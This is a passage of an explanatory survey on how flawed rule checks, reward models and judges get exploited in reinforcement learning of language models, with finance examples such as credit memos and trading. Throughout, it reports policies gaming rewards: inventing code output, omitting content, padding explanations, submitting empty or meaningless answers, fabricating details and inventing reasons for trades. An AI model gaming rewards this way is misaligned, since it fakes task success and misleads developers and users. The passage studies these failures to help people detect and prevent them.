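False positives were more harmful. One checker accepted any answer within a set percentage of the correct one. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer fell within that tolerance. The false positive rate was then near 1 and J was near 0, so nearly every rollout passed and accuracy plateaued. A developer who sets a generous tolerance for financial ratios runs the same risk, because the reward doesn't favour answers that are more precise than the checker requires.

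Halving the checker's tolerance made the training result worse when the remaining range lay entirely on one side of the correct answer. The checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but it now rewarded answers that were consistently too high or too low. A checker's initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to the result of training.

The researchers also built checkers that accepted any answer containing a particular word. With an exact check, accuracy reached 85.6 per cent. When the word was a common conversational opening, accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. When it was a word associated with computer code, accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, because the policy began writing code it could not run and making up the output.

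The difference comes from what else the policy does when it uses the word. Egashira and colleagues measure this by averaging the advantages that an exact check would have given to all rollouts containing a pattern. If this conditional advantage is positive, the pattern tends to accompany good answers, and rewarding it leads to a plateau. If it is negative and the pattern is common at the start, the reward pushes the policy towards bad answers and accuracy collapses. If it is negative and the pattern is rare, the policy usually drops the pattern before it does harm.

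Results on weak software tests may conflict because only some exploits carry over between tasks. The policy can learn a trick that works on many tasks, but a wrong program that happens to pass one task's tests gives it little to reuse on the next. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, false positives did not become more common during training.

Longer training does not fix a plateau or a collapse, but using an exact check on some steps can help. When one step in ten used an exact check, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse took an exact check every second step. In most cases the policy kept the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct answers.

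Wrong reference answers also cause systematic errors, because the checker rewards the same wrong answer each time the question comes up. Gupta and Joshi report annotation errors in 62 per cent of one sample of database-query questions. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers replaced half the reference answers with wrong ones. None of the improved training algorithms they tried did better than plain GRPO at widening the range of problems the model could solve, and only rechecking the reference answers solved the problem.

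### Constraints met at the expense of the answer

A checker can also work as designed and still reward the wrong thing, because it tests a stand-in for what the developer wants. The earlier check on a client's bond portfolio, for example, tested whether the portfolio stayed within the limits but not whether it was a good investment.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured how training on rule checks affects the quality of written answers. Their prompts combined a request with constraints that a program can test, such as a word count or a required format. GPT-5.6 Sol graded how well each answer met the request, from 1 to 10. Across five model configurations, training on the constraints alone raised the share of test prompts where the model met every constraint from 27.0 to 44.9 per cent, but the average grade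 fell from 4.5 to 3.0. The grade fell by 2.1 points on prompts where the model went from failing the constraints to passing, and by 1.3 on prompts where it had already passed before training. The model had learned to leave out much of the answer, because a shorter text has fewer places to break a rule.

The researchers use Bayes' rule to identify what the reward leaves out. For a request x, constraints c and answer y,

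p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x)

The first factor is whether the answer meets the constraints, and the second is whether it is a likely answer to the request. The rule check covers only the first. A copy of the model from before training can estimate the second by calculating the answer's probability given the request without the constraints.

Adding that probability directly to the reward made things worse, because the policy began to write long, repetitive text that was easy for the older copy to predict. The proposed remedy, CALIF, gives a bonus only when the probability falls within a range. For each prompt, the older copy writes one answer with the constraints and one without, and the probabilities of these two answers set the lower and upper limits. A rollout that meets at least one constraint gets an extra 0.1 if its probability is between the limits, only the ordinary reward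 if it is below them, and a reward of 0 if it is above them.

The results for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, show how the remedies compare.

| Reward | Prompts with every constraint met | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 |
| Rule check | 41.4% | 2.16 |
| Rule check plus direct probability bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 |
| Rule check with a strong penalty on drift from the original model | 23.0% | 3.98 |
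| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 |

CALIF preserved answer quality but lost about two-thirds of the gain in constraints met. The strong drift penalty prevented nearly all learning. Yoon and colleagues also tried a bonus from a judge on two larger models. On Tülu 3 8B, the stronger of two judges led to higher-quality answers than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23), but the answers met every constraint on fewer prompts (26.9 against 29.8 per cent). The judge had an advantage in the quality comparison because it used the same prompt as the final evaluation.

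A probability bonus would discourage a model being trained to write credit memos from meeting a word limit by omitting the analysis. It would do little to prevent a wrong debt ratio, because a sentence with the wrong figure can be just as probable as one with the right figure.

### An exact reward for explanations

In the constraint experiments, a language model still judged quality. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which a program can calculate the true quality of every rollout. Access rules allow or block a software agent's action based on facts such as the user's role and any previous violations. The model being trained receives the facts, the rules and the decision, and writes a short explanation of the decision. A bank faces a similar task when it has to explain why it stopped a payment.

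The facts can take only 124,416 combinations, so a program can try them all. It finds every minimal sufficient reason, meaning a set of facts that settles the decision whatever the other facts are, and from which nothing can go. An explanation's precision, P, is the share of the facts it cites that belong to at least one such reason. Its recall, R, is the largest share of any single reason that it covers. The exact reward is

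2PR / (P + R)

minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. Suppose three facts settle a decision, and an explanation cites those three and five irrelevant ones. Precision is 3/8, recall is 1, and the reward is 0.55.

The researchers then made seven worse checkers, each with one fault that developers might introduce. Before training, they measured each checker's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. They trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against each checker and scored each trained model with the exact reward on 96 new cases. The model scored 0.731 before this training. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs.

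| Checker | Selection error | True quality after training | Steps with no signal, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency: do the cited facts settle the decision? | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Outcome only: is the stated decision right? | 0.453 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Misreads 5% of facts at random | 0.080 | 0.821 | 0 |
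| Misreads 15% | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| Misreads 30% | 0.351 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Confuses similar facts | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language model identifies the cited facts | 0.090 | 0.865 | 26 |

The sufficiency check has no penalty for irrelevant facts, so the policy learned to add them. In the first run, the average number of facts it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5. On the new cases, the check's score ended at 0.940, while true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The explanations became slightly shorter, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the extra facts. The recall-only check also lacks this penalty and led the policy to add irrelevant facts too. On average, both checks score explanations above their true quality.

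A checker with outdated rules did no clear harm, even though its scores were often far too low. It usually ranked the explanations for one decision in the right order, and GRPO learns mainly from that order. The language model also ranked them well in the one run that used it.

Random misreading did more harm than earlier work on noise would suggest. An explanation can cite any of ten facts, so misreading each with a probability of 15 per cent changes the result for about 80 per cent of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰). A 15 per cent error rate per fact therefore produces much more noise than the same rate per answer.

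### Rewards that give no signal

The outcome-only check failed because every explanation stated the right decision. In nearly every group, all the explanations therefore received the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no training signal. True quality drifted down to 0.714.

The remedy for uniform groups depends on their cause. If the questions are too easy or too hard, the developer can replace them, or discard uniform groups and sample others, as Wang and colleagues did for the Mint models. That would not have helped here, because the explanations differed in quality but the checker scored only the decision. To get a useful signal, the developer has to check the explanations too.

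An exact reward can also fail to provide a training signal. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained on real access policies, most decisions depended on only one or two facts, and the model already scored 0.759. The exact reward gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps, and the outcome-only check gave none in 149.

### What did not replicate

The researchers repeated the experiment with different software, two models and several training settings. In all ten comparisons, the sufficiency check left the policy worse than the exact reward did, and in seven the difference was more than twice its standard error. The damage was smaller than in the original experiment, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218. The researchers tested whether the number of trained weights, numerical precision or longer training explained why the damage was smaller, and none did.

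They had also fitted a formula to the original runs:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a signal

β was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, which score explanations too low on average. In the replication, the values were 0.565 and 0.175. Optimistic errors did more damage in both cases, but a developer could not use the formula to predict how much damage they would do. No model had more than about 4 billion parameters, and several of the original results come from a single run.

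The exact reward does not always penalise padding. On real access policies that none of the models had seen, the model trained to pad its explanations scored 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the two trained on the exact reward. These differences are within the margin of error. A program calculates the reward exactly, but the designers still had to choose how to weigh precision against recall.

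### Testing a checker before training

Measuring selection error requires no training run, but it does require a better grader for comparison. Fuzzing, a standard way to test software by feeding it difficult inputs, needs only answers that the tester knows to be right or wrong. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) fuzzed checkers for arithmetic, code and tool calls (structured requests that an agent sends to other software). Each checker had a deliberately buggy version and a stricter one.

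The buggy checkers accepted 83 per cent of wrong arithmetic answers, 87 per cent of wrong tool calls and 56 per cent of wrong programs. The strict ones accepted none of the same cases. Adding the stricter rules one at a time showed which mattered most:

- For arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer cut the false positive rate from 83 to 23 per cent, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the rest.
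- For tool calls, the largest reduction, from 75 to 37 per cent, came from checking the values in the request as well as its structure.
- For code, checking what the program returned instead of what it printed cut the rate from 55 to 26 per cent, and hidden tests brought it to zero.

These rates describe bugs that Ray added on purpose, so they do not measure how common such bugs are. The study also used a simple learning algorithm, rather than a language model, to choose among stock answers. With the buggy checkers, the algorithm earned almost the full reward even though fewer than one in five of its answers were right.

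The study also tested existing software. The checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the correct value without giving it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60. Ray warns that strict checkers can reject right answers, but this one accepted all 40 right answers in the test.

The faults that fuzzing finds still need to be repaired. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of 16 sampled programs per task predicted where MBPP's tests would reward wrong code, and that repairing the 18 worst test sets roughly halved the problem. Another project used an automated loop to repair 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

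A checker can have a low false positive rate only because it rejects answers it cannot read. In Ray's study, a widely used tool for checking structured data rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but it could not read any of them and would have rejected right ones in the same format too. A test of a checker should therefore include right answers as well as wrong ones, and count how many of each the checker can read.

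## How learned reward models and judges go wrong

A developer can find and repair a fault in a rule check by reading its code, but a learned reward model's errors lie in millions or billions of weights, which can't be read this way. The worst errors tend to occur on answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and training the policy gradually pushes it to write such answers.

### Why optimisation outruns the score

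Suppose a reward model's score for a credit memo is the memo's true quality plus an error. Keeping the highest-scoring of many memos selects for quality, but also for lucky errors. If quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

When answer quality and the reward model's error have equal variances, half of any gain in score is real. Quality still rises with the score, so this alone cannot explain why training eventually makes answers worse. The errors must also grow as the policy changes. For example, if longer memos in the labelled data were better because they covered more risks, the reward model may learn to favour length. The policy can then pad memos with repetition until they are far longer than any in that data.

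Some errors are harmless. A reward model that scores every memo five points too high still ranks them perfectly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses such a constant error to show that an imperfect score need not lead to decline. As with rule checks, the damage depends on whether the errors favour something the policy can learn to do more often.

### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

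To measure the effect, researchers need a trusted score for thousands of answers, and human labels are too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to pick the better answer in 100,000 pairs and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those choices. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

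They used two methods, PPO and best-of-n sampling. The second leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measured how far each method had moved the answers from those of the starting policy. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score followed

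best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain in gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and is zero at d = 5. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it later predicted results up to n = 60,000.

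Larger proxies had a smaller β. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same data were no better than one. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, yet both peaked at almost the same divergence. Because the gold model defines what is good, the curves cannot account for any mistakes that human labellers would make.

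### What later work confirmed and changed

Methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, also suffer from overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits these methods' results too. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality.

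Gao and colleagues had found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The best of N draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, and M comparisons can give information about at most 2M answers. Beyond a certain divergence, the policy is therefore optimising against information that the data does not contain. It follows that developers should raise the limit on drift with the logarithm of the data. The returns are slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40 per cent. The formula fitted peak gold scores closely, though for the smallest reward model log M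 without the square root did about as well. The experiments selected or reweighted a fixed policy's answers and did not train a policy.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (October 2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies for 600 steps against reward models from both families, with a penalty on drift. By the end, 41 to 66 per cent of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score. The gold score had levelled off instead of falling, a milder result that the researchers credit to the penalty.

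The gold score stayed flat even though the policies' behaviour changed greatly. Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained against it invented details about non-existent laws, studies and companies in 97 to 100 per cent of test questions, compared with 83 to 95 per cent before training. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent. Policies trained against it left 67 to 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. A model trained to write credit memos against a reward model like the Qwen one could learn to quote a debt ratio whether or not it had seen the accounts.

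Steeper declines also occur, as in *Better Call Reward* (2026), where GRPO training on a proxy reward cut a legal model's accuracy by 43 percentage points. Of its answers to 320 test questions, 141 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers also became 86 words longer on average and used more citations and legal jargon. In medicine, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a training run graded by rubric in which the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score rose to 72 per cent.

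### A more accurate grader that failed in training

Although a reference answer makes grading easier, a grader that has one can still be unsafe to train against. Huang and colleagues found this with their hybrid design, in which a language model rechecks the answers that math-verify rejects. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second grader, and 55.0 per cent when trained with math-verify alone.

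The researchers then fine-tuned the second grader on about 20,000 examples that agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts. On a fixed set of answers that math-verify had not accepted, its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62, and its precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) rose from 0.68 to 0.73. But it worked less well as a reward. After about 450 steps, the training reward jumped, while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to submit near-empty answers or long stretches of meaningless text, which the fine-tuned grader accepted.

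The team repeated the experiment on a harder mathematics set, Skywork-OR1, and on general science questions that include some finance. The table gives each run's best result, in per cent, so it understates the collapses.

| Reward | First mathematics set | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rule check | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rule check, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
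| Rule check, then the team's fine-tuned grader | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The policy exploited the team's grader in all three runs, and on science it ended up performing worse than before training. Like the team's grader, general-verifier is a fine-tuned model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, but the runs that used it showed no such collapse. Fine-tuning this kind of grader therefore adds a risk of failure but does not make failure certain.

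Huang and colleagues wrote 13 types of meaningless or manipulative answer to look for weaknesses that the policy had not found, and tried them on 471 problems. Every grader that reasons in writing accepted some of them. One accepted 77.9 per cent of a single type, and general-verifier accepted up to 28.5 per cent. xVerify-3B, a discriminative grader that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted at most 1.1 per cent of the six main types. The researchers suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chances to influence the verdict. They then trained a policy with xVerify-3B as the second grader. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and the policy scored 21.7 per cent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, slightly above the 20.4 per cent scored by the best of the other runs on the same data.

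The grader's accuracy on a fixed test set misled the researchers because the set contained models' genuine attempts at the problem. Almost none of those would be empty, so a grader that accepts empty answers loses no accuracy on the test but can ruin a training run.

Later results are similar. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 mathematics runs trained with a yes-or-no judge collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers. The behaviour was established within about 170 steps. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), graders that reason before scoring beat those that don't on fixed data, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them. Even a grader that resists hacking may not improve the policy much. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, xVerify classified answers far more accurately than math-verify but improved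 the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

### Empty answers, surface form and shared errors

Gupta and Joshi also collect the rates at which prompted judges approved answers consisting only of a symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, the rate was 80.6 per cent for Llama-3-70B, 66.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6 per cent for GPT-4o and 6.0 per cent for OpenAI's o1. These are all older models, but the larger ones among them were not reliably less prone to this error.

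Process reward models can reward text for looking like reasoning. In one experiment in the survey, a policy trained against such a model lost 43 per cent of its gain in reward when the researchers rephrased its answers. In another, using a process reward model to score final answers cut accuracy on school arithmetic from 71 to 31 per cent. The mathematics reward model that failed in the Fin-PRM comparison may have had a similar weakness, but nobody tested it for one.

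Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. The standard formula for the number of independent votes they are worth gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such case. At the same correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited panel would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. A bank that uses judges from several companies gets extra protection only to the extent that their errors differ.

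### A judge's reward for financial advice

In August 2026, researchers at the accounting-software company Intuit trained a model on a task with no reference answers (Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues, 2026, *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation*). They gave Qwen3.5-27B a summary of a small company's finances and asked for one action to raise gross profit, with reasons and an estimate of its effect. They did not train it to copy companies' past decisions, because these were often poor.

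Claude Opus 4.5 judged each recommendation on eleven yes-or-no criteria. The first is that the action would avoid significant harm to the business. A recommendation that fails this criterion, such as dropping a company's main product, scores 0 however well argued. Otherwise the score is the share of the other ten criteria met, which include citing a figure from the accounts, naming a supplier or product, acknowledging the main risk and targeting an item large enough to matter. The reward subtracts up to 0.2 for very long reasoning, and output that software cannot read gets −0.5. In early runs without the length penalty, the reasoning grew until the output became unusable. Without a penalty on drift, the policy moved away from the original model.

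Training raised the judge's score from 8.46 to 9.51 out of 10, the highest of any system tested. Since the same judge had supplied the reward, the increase mainly shows that the optimisation worked. Most of the judge's criteria concern how complete and well supported the advice looks, and none uses what happened to companies that followed similar advice.

### Estimating the business value

For a separate check, the researchers used records of companies' actions and of how their gross profit changed over the following year. A different language model matched each recommendation to one of 60 standard actions, or to none. The researchers then asked how much an action changes gross profit growth, using similar companies that took a different action from the list as the comparison.

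A simple comparison would mislead, because companies that raise prices may already be doing well. The researchers therefore trained one model to predict the probability e that a company takes the action, and another to predict its growth with the action (μ₁) and without it (μ₀). If Y is actual growth and A is 1 for companies that took the action and 0 for the rest, the estimate for one company is

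(μ₁ − μ₀) + (A / e)(Y − μ₁) − ((1 − A) / (1 − e))(Y − μ₀)

Suppose the model predicts that a company will grow by 6 per cent if it raises prices and by 4 per cent if it doesn't. The company had a 25 per cent chance of raising prices, did so, and grew by 7 per cent. The predicted effect is 2 points and the correction adds (7 − 6)/0.25 = 4 points, so the estimate is 6 points. Single estimates are noisy, so the researchers averaged them within groups of companies that were about equally likely to take the action. Each new recommendation then received the average for its action and group.

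Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it is right on average if either the probability model or the growth model is correct. It still requires the records to contain everything that affects both the decision and the outcome. If owners hire staff because they won a contract that isn't in the accounts, the estimated effect of hiring will wrongly include the contract's profit. The estimator also needs enough similar companies on both sides of each comparison, and the researchers excluded groups that were too small.

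| System | Judge's score (out of 10) | Estimated lift in gross-profit growth | Recommendations with a negative estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3.5-27B | 9.51 | 0.0228 | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.37 | 0.0104 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.98 | −0.0025 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.95 | 0.0082 | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.71 | 0.0028 | 32.0% |
| Original Qwen3.5-27B | 8.46 | 0.0170 | 19.4% |

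The trained model comes first on both measures, but the two rank the other models differently. The original Qwen model is last with the judge but second on estimated lift. Claude Opus 4.5, which is also the judge, places third in its own ranking and last on lift. Ben Shoham and colleagues conclude that the judge rewards well-formed advice, while the estimate rewards sensible actions. Errors in the estimate could also explain some of the difference.

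Estimated lift rose by 34 per cent with training. The policy never trained on this estimate and so had no opportunity to exploit it, which makes the rise evidence that the policy learned more than how to score well with the judge. The comparison with commercial models is weaker evidence of this, because more than half of the trained model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 existed before training.

The estimate also leaves out most of the advice's content. Advice to renegotiate with the wrong supplier gets the same value as advice to renegotiate with the right one, if both match the same action and group. The confidence intervals cover variation between samples of each model's advice, but not uncertainty in the estimated effects. If the records overstate the benefit of one action, a model that often recommends it will look better in every sample. Only a trial in which some companies follow the advice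 and others don't could show whether the advice raises profit.

### Ways to limit the damage

One way to counter overoptimisation is to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that spreading the same total drift d over k successive reward models adds βd ln k to the gold score, so each doubling of k adds the same amount.

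Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested the idea with a stronger model in the role of the expert. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and first graded them itself, using the expert's instructions. Training on those grades achieved 8 per cent of the improvement that came from training on the expert's own scores. Regularly fine-tuning the grader on fresh feedback from the expert raised this to about 80 per cent with up to 20 times fewer expert grades, and to 100 per cent with 3 times fewer. The expert's written comments mattered, because a grader trained only on the expert's scores failed within 200 steps of every update. The researchers ran each method only once or twice. The version that reached 100 per cent started with 20,000 graded stories and added 10,000 at each update. At a minute per story, a human expert would need about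 two months of full-time work to grade the first batch.

A penalty on drift takes far fewer resources, but it limits good changes along with bad ones. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and it did not raise the score reached at a given divergence. Wang, Du and colleagues' flat gold scores are consistent with this, since the penalty prevented most of the decline but the higher proxy scores did not bring better quality.

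A grader that isn't used in training can show when to stop training, as GPT-4o did for Huang and colleagues. It needs to have different weaknesses from the training grader. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that were trained against reasoning judges and produced answers that also got undeservedly high scores from the stronger judge meant to measure true quality.

Developers can also build some audits into the reward. Wang, Du and colleagues replaced the proxy score with the gold score on a random share of answers and penalised those that the proxy had overrated by a wide margin. They made each penalty smaller when audits were more frequent, so that the average penalty stayed constant. Two independent judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's 71.4 per cent of the time with audits on 20 per cent of answers, 67.2 per cent with audits on 2 per cent, and 66.6 per cent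 with none. When audits were rare, the heavier penalties let a few answers dominate each update. Two common remedies, a length penalty (60.4 per cent) and taking the lower of two reward models' scores (61.4 per cent), did worse than no audit.

Combining a rule check with a model works best when the model has a narrow role. Huang and colleagues' hybrid improved accuracy but increased training time by 25.7 per cent. Their fine-tuned grader failed in the same design because it could overrule the rule check and accept nonsensical answers. Gupta and Joshi report a safer arrangement, in which a process reward model scores a group of rollouts only when all of them fail the rule check. The model provides a training signal for groups that would otherwise have none, and this arrangement avoided the reward hacking that occurred when the model alone gave the reward. For a credit memo, a developer could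 count the judge's score only if a program confirms every ratio in the text. That would remove the reward for invented ratios, but the judge would still decide whether the lending recommendation is sound.

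## Market returns as a reward

A program can calculate the return on a share exactly from public prices at almost no cost. A recommendation to buy or sell therefore meets three of the four conditions for a rule check, but it fails the fourth because a profitable recommendation is not necessarily sound.

A master's thesis, *Towards Smarter Trading* (Li, 2026), has an example of each mismatch. On 16 January 2026, a small Llama model trained on trading profits recommended buying GameStop. The only evidence it gave was the name of a price indicator, but the share price rose 13.79 per cent over the next five trading days. On 6 February, the model recommended Apple because of strong earnings and record iPhone sales. Both facts were true, but the share price fell 7.95 per cent. Training with a reward based on returns makes answers like the GameStop one more likely and answers like the Apple one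 less likely.

### The arithmetic of signal and noise

Suppose an analyst's calls earn 0.05 per cent a day on average, with a standard deviation (volatility) of 2 per cent. Over the 252 trading days of a year, this edge adds up to about 12.6 per cent before costs, which would be valuable to almost any fund. If daily returns follow a bell curve, the chance that one call makes money is

Φ(0.05 / 2) = Φ(0.025) ≈ 0.51

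where Φ gives the area under the curve. A coin toss makes money half the time. As a pass-or-fail test of skill, a day's profit therefore has a false positive rate of 50 per cent and a false negative rate of 49 per cent. The factor J, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a useless one, is 0.01.

Averaging over many days reduces the noise, but slowly. The standard error of an average over n independent days is 2/√n per cent, and the edge reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual 5 per cent level, when

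n = (1.96 × 2 / 0.05)² ≈ 6,100

That is about 24 years of trading. Even then, a real edge of this size would pass the test only half the time. An 80 per cent chance of passing would take about 50 years.

The calculation assumes one position a day, independent returns, a constant edge and volatility, and no trading costs. The constant edge is the least realistic assumption, since few trading strategies work equally well for 24 years. Measuring returns more often does not reduce the time needed. Over a period of length T, the expected gain grows with T and the noise with √T, so only a longer period gives a better estimate of the average return. This point goes back to Merton's *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market* (1980). Holding many shares does reduce the time needed, and a hundred independent positions a day would cut it from 6,100 days to about 61. If the positions have a correlation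 of 0.1 with each other, however, they are worth only about nine independent ones, and the time needed is about 670 days.

Investors often express the same ratio as a Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility, scaled to a year. The analyst's Sharpe ratio is about 0.4. A Sharpe ratio measured over T years has to exceed roughly 1.96/√T to differ from zero at the 5 per cent level. That minimum is 3.4 for a four-month test and 1.2 for a test of two and a half years. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (2019) gives tables of these minimums that also allow for correlation between successive returns.

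In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had language models rank 100 US shares on each of 241 days in 2024 and tested whether more reasoning before the ranking raised returns. The largest gain was 0.062 per cent a day after costs, close to the edge in the example, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.072 to +0.196. The experiment produced more than 800,000 predictions but only about one year of portfolio returns. At the same volatility, it would take about four and a half years of data to distinguish a gain of that size from zero.

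Sampling more rollouts does not add information about the market either. All rollouts for the same day are scored against the same prices, so a share that rose by luck earns the same reward whenever training returns to that day. GRPO's comparison within the group removes the market's overall rise or fall, which affects every rollout, but not the luck of individual shares. Errors in market rewards therefore persist, unlike the random errors in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, and the policy can learn them.

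### Trade-R1: a check on the reasoning

The fullest attempt to deal with this problem is *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, January 2026), from the Chinese AI company StepFun and its partners. Each prompt contains a day's news, market data and comments from executives and analysts, along with one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for companies recovering from distress. The policy, Qwen3-8B, writes its reasoning and selects shares. The market reward r is the return on those shares over the next ten days, less the return on an index and the cost of buying and selling:

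r = portfolio return − index return − 2 × 0.15%

A portfolio that gains 4 per cent while the index gains 1 per cent therefore earns 2.7.

The researchers trained on mainland Chinese shares (A-shares) from July 2024 to June 2025. With 15 styles a day, a year provides roughly 3,600 prompts but only about 24 separate ten-day windows. Choosing a share that rose strongly that year could earn a reward on many prompts, whatever the news. Sun and colleagues say that policies trained on returns alone memorise past winners and invent reasons for choosing them. In their test, this training lowered a score for how consistent the reasoning was from 0.90 to 0.44 and raised the rate of invented claims from 1.9 to 22.5 per cent.

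Their remedy is to have a judge, Doubao-seed-1.8, check the reasoning. The prompts average nearly 30,000 tokens, and judges miss details in texts of that length, so software first collects the relevant evidence. It finds every passage that mentions a selected share and keeps those closest in meaning to the policy's output. This cuts the judge's input to about 10,000 tokens and halves the time for each evaluation. The judge then gives three scores from 0 to 1:

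- Factuality measures whether the evidence supports the reasoning.
- Deduction measures whether the decision follows from the reasoning.
- Consistency measures whether the decision agrees with the evidence.

Their average, s, enters the reward in one of two ways. The fixed-effect reward adds it to the return:

r + 2s

The dynamic-effect reward uses it to scale the return:

r × (0.5 + s) if r is positive, and r × (2 − s) otherwise

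A simpler design would multiply r by s, but then bad reasoning would reduce the penalty for a loss. The table shows the effect, with returns in percentage points.

| Excess return r | Reasoning score s | r × s | Fixed-effect | Dynamic-effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| +4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| −4 | 0.9 | −3.6 | −2.2 | −4.4 |
| −4 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −3.6 | −7.2 |

A policy trained on r × s learned this evasion. Its reasoning scored 0.711 on profitable choices and 0.578 on losing ones, while the reasoning of the policy trained with the dynamic-effect reward scored 0.966 on losing ones.

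Neither reward removes luck, since a badly reasoned gain in the table still receives far more than a well-reasoned loss. Sun and colleagues argue that the dynamic-effect reward improves the signal-to-noise ratio because it halves the reward for a lucky gain with worthless reasoning. But it also multiplies the reward for a gain with perfect reasoning by 1.5, which amplifies the luck in the return as much as the skill. The judge's score mainly adds a second objective, that the policy should give grounded reasons for its choices.

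### What Trade-R1 achieved

The test ran from July to October 2025, on A-shares and on US shares, which the policy had not traded in training. The table gives averages over five training runs, with standard deviations for the returns.

| System | A-share return | Sharpe ratio | Reasoning score | US return | Sharpe ratio | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 17.9% | 3.31 | – | 10.4% | 2.42 | – |
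| Qwen3-8B before training | 32.6 ± 2.6% | 2.79 | 0.897 | 16.9 ± 4.0% | 2.18 | 0.774 |
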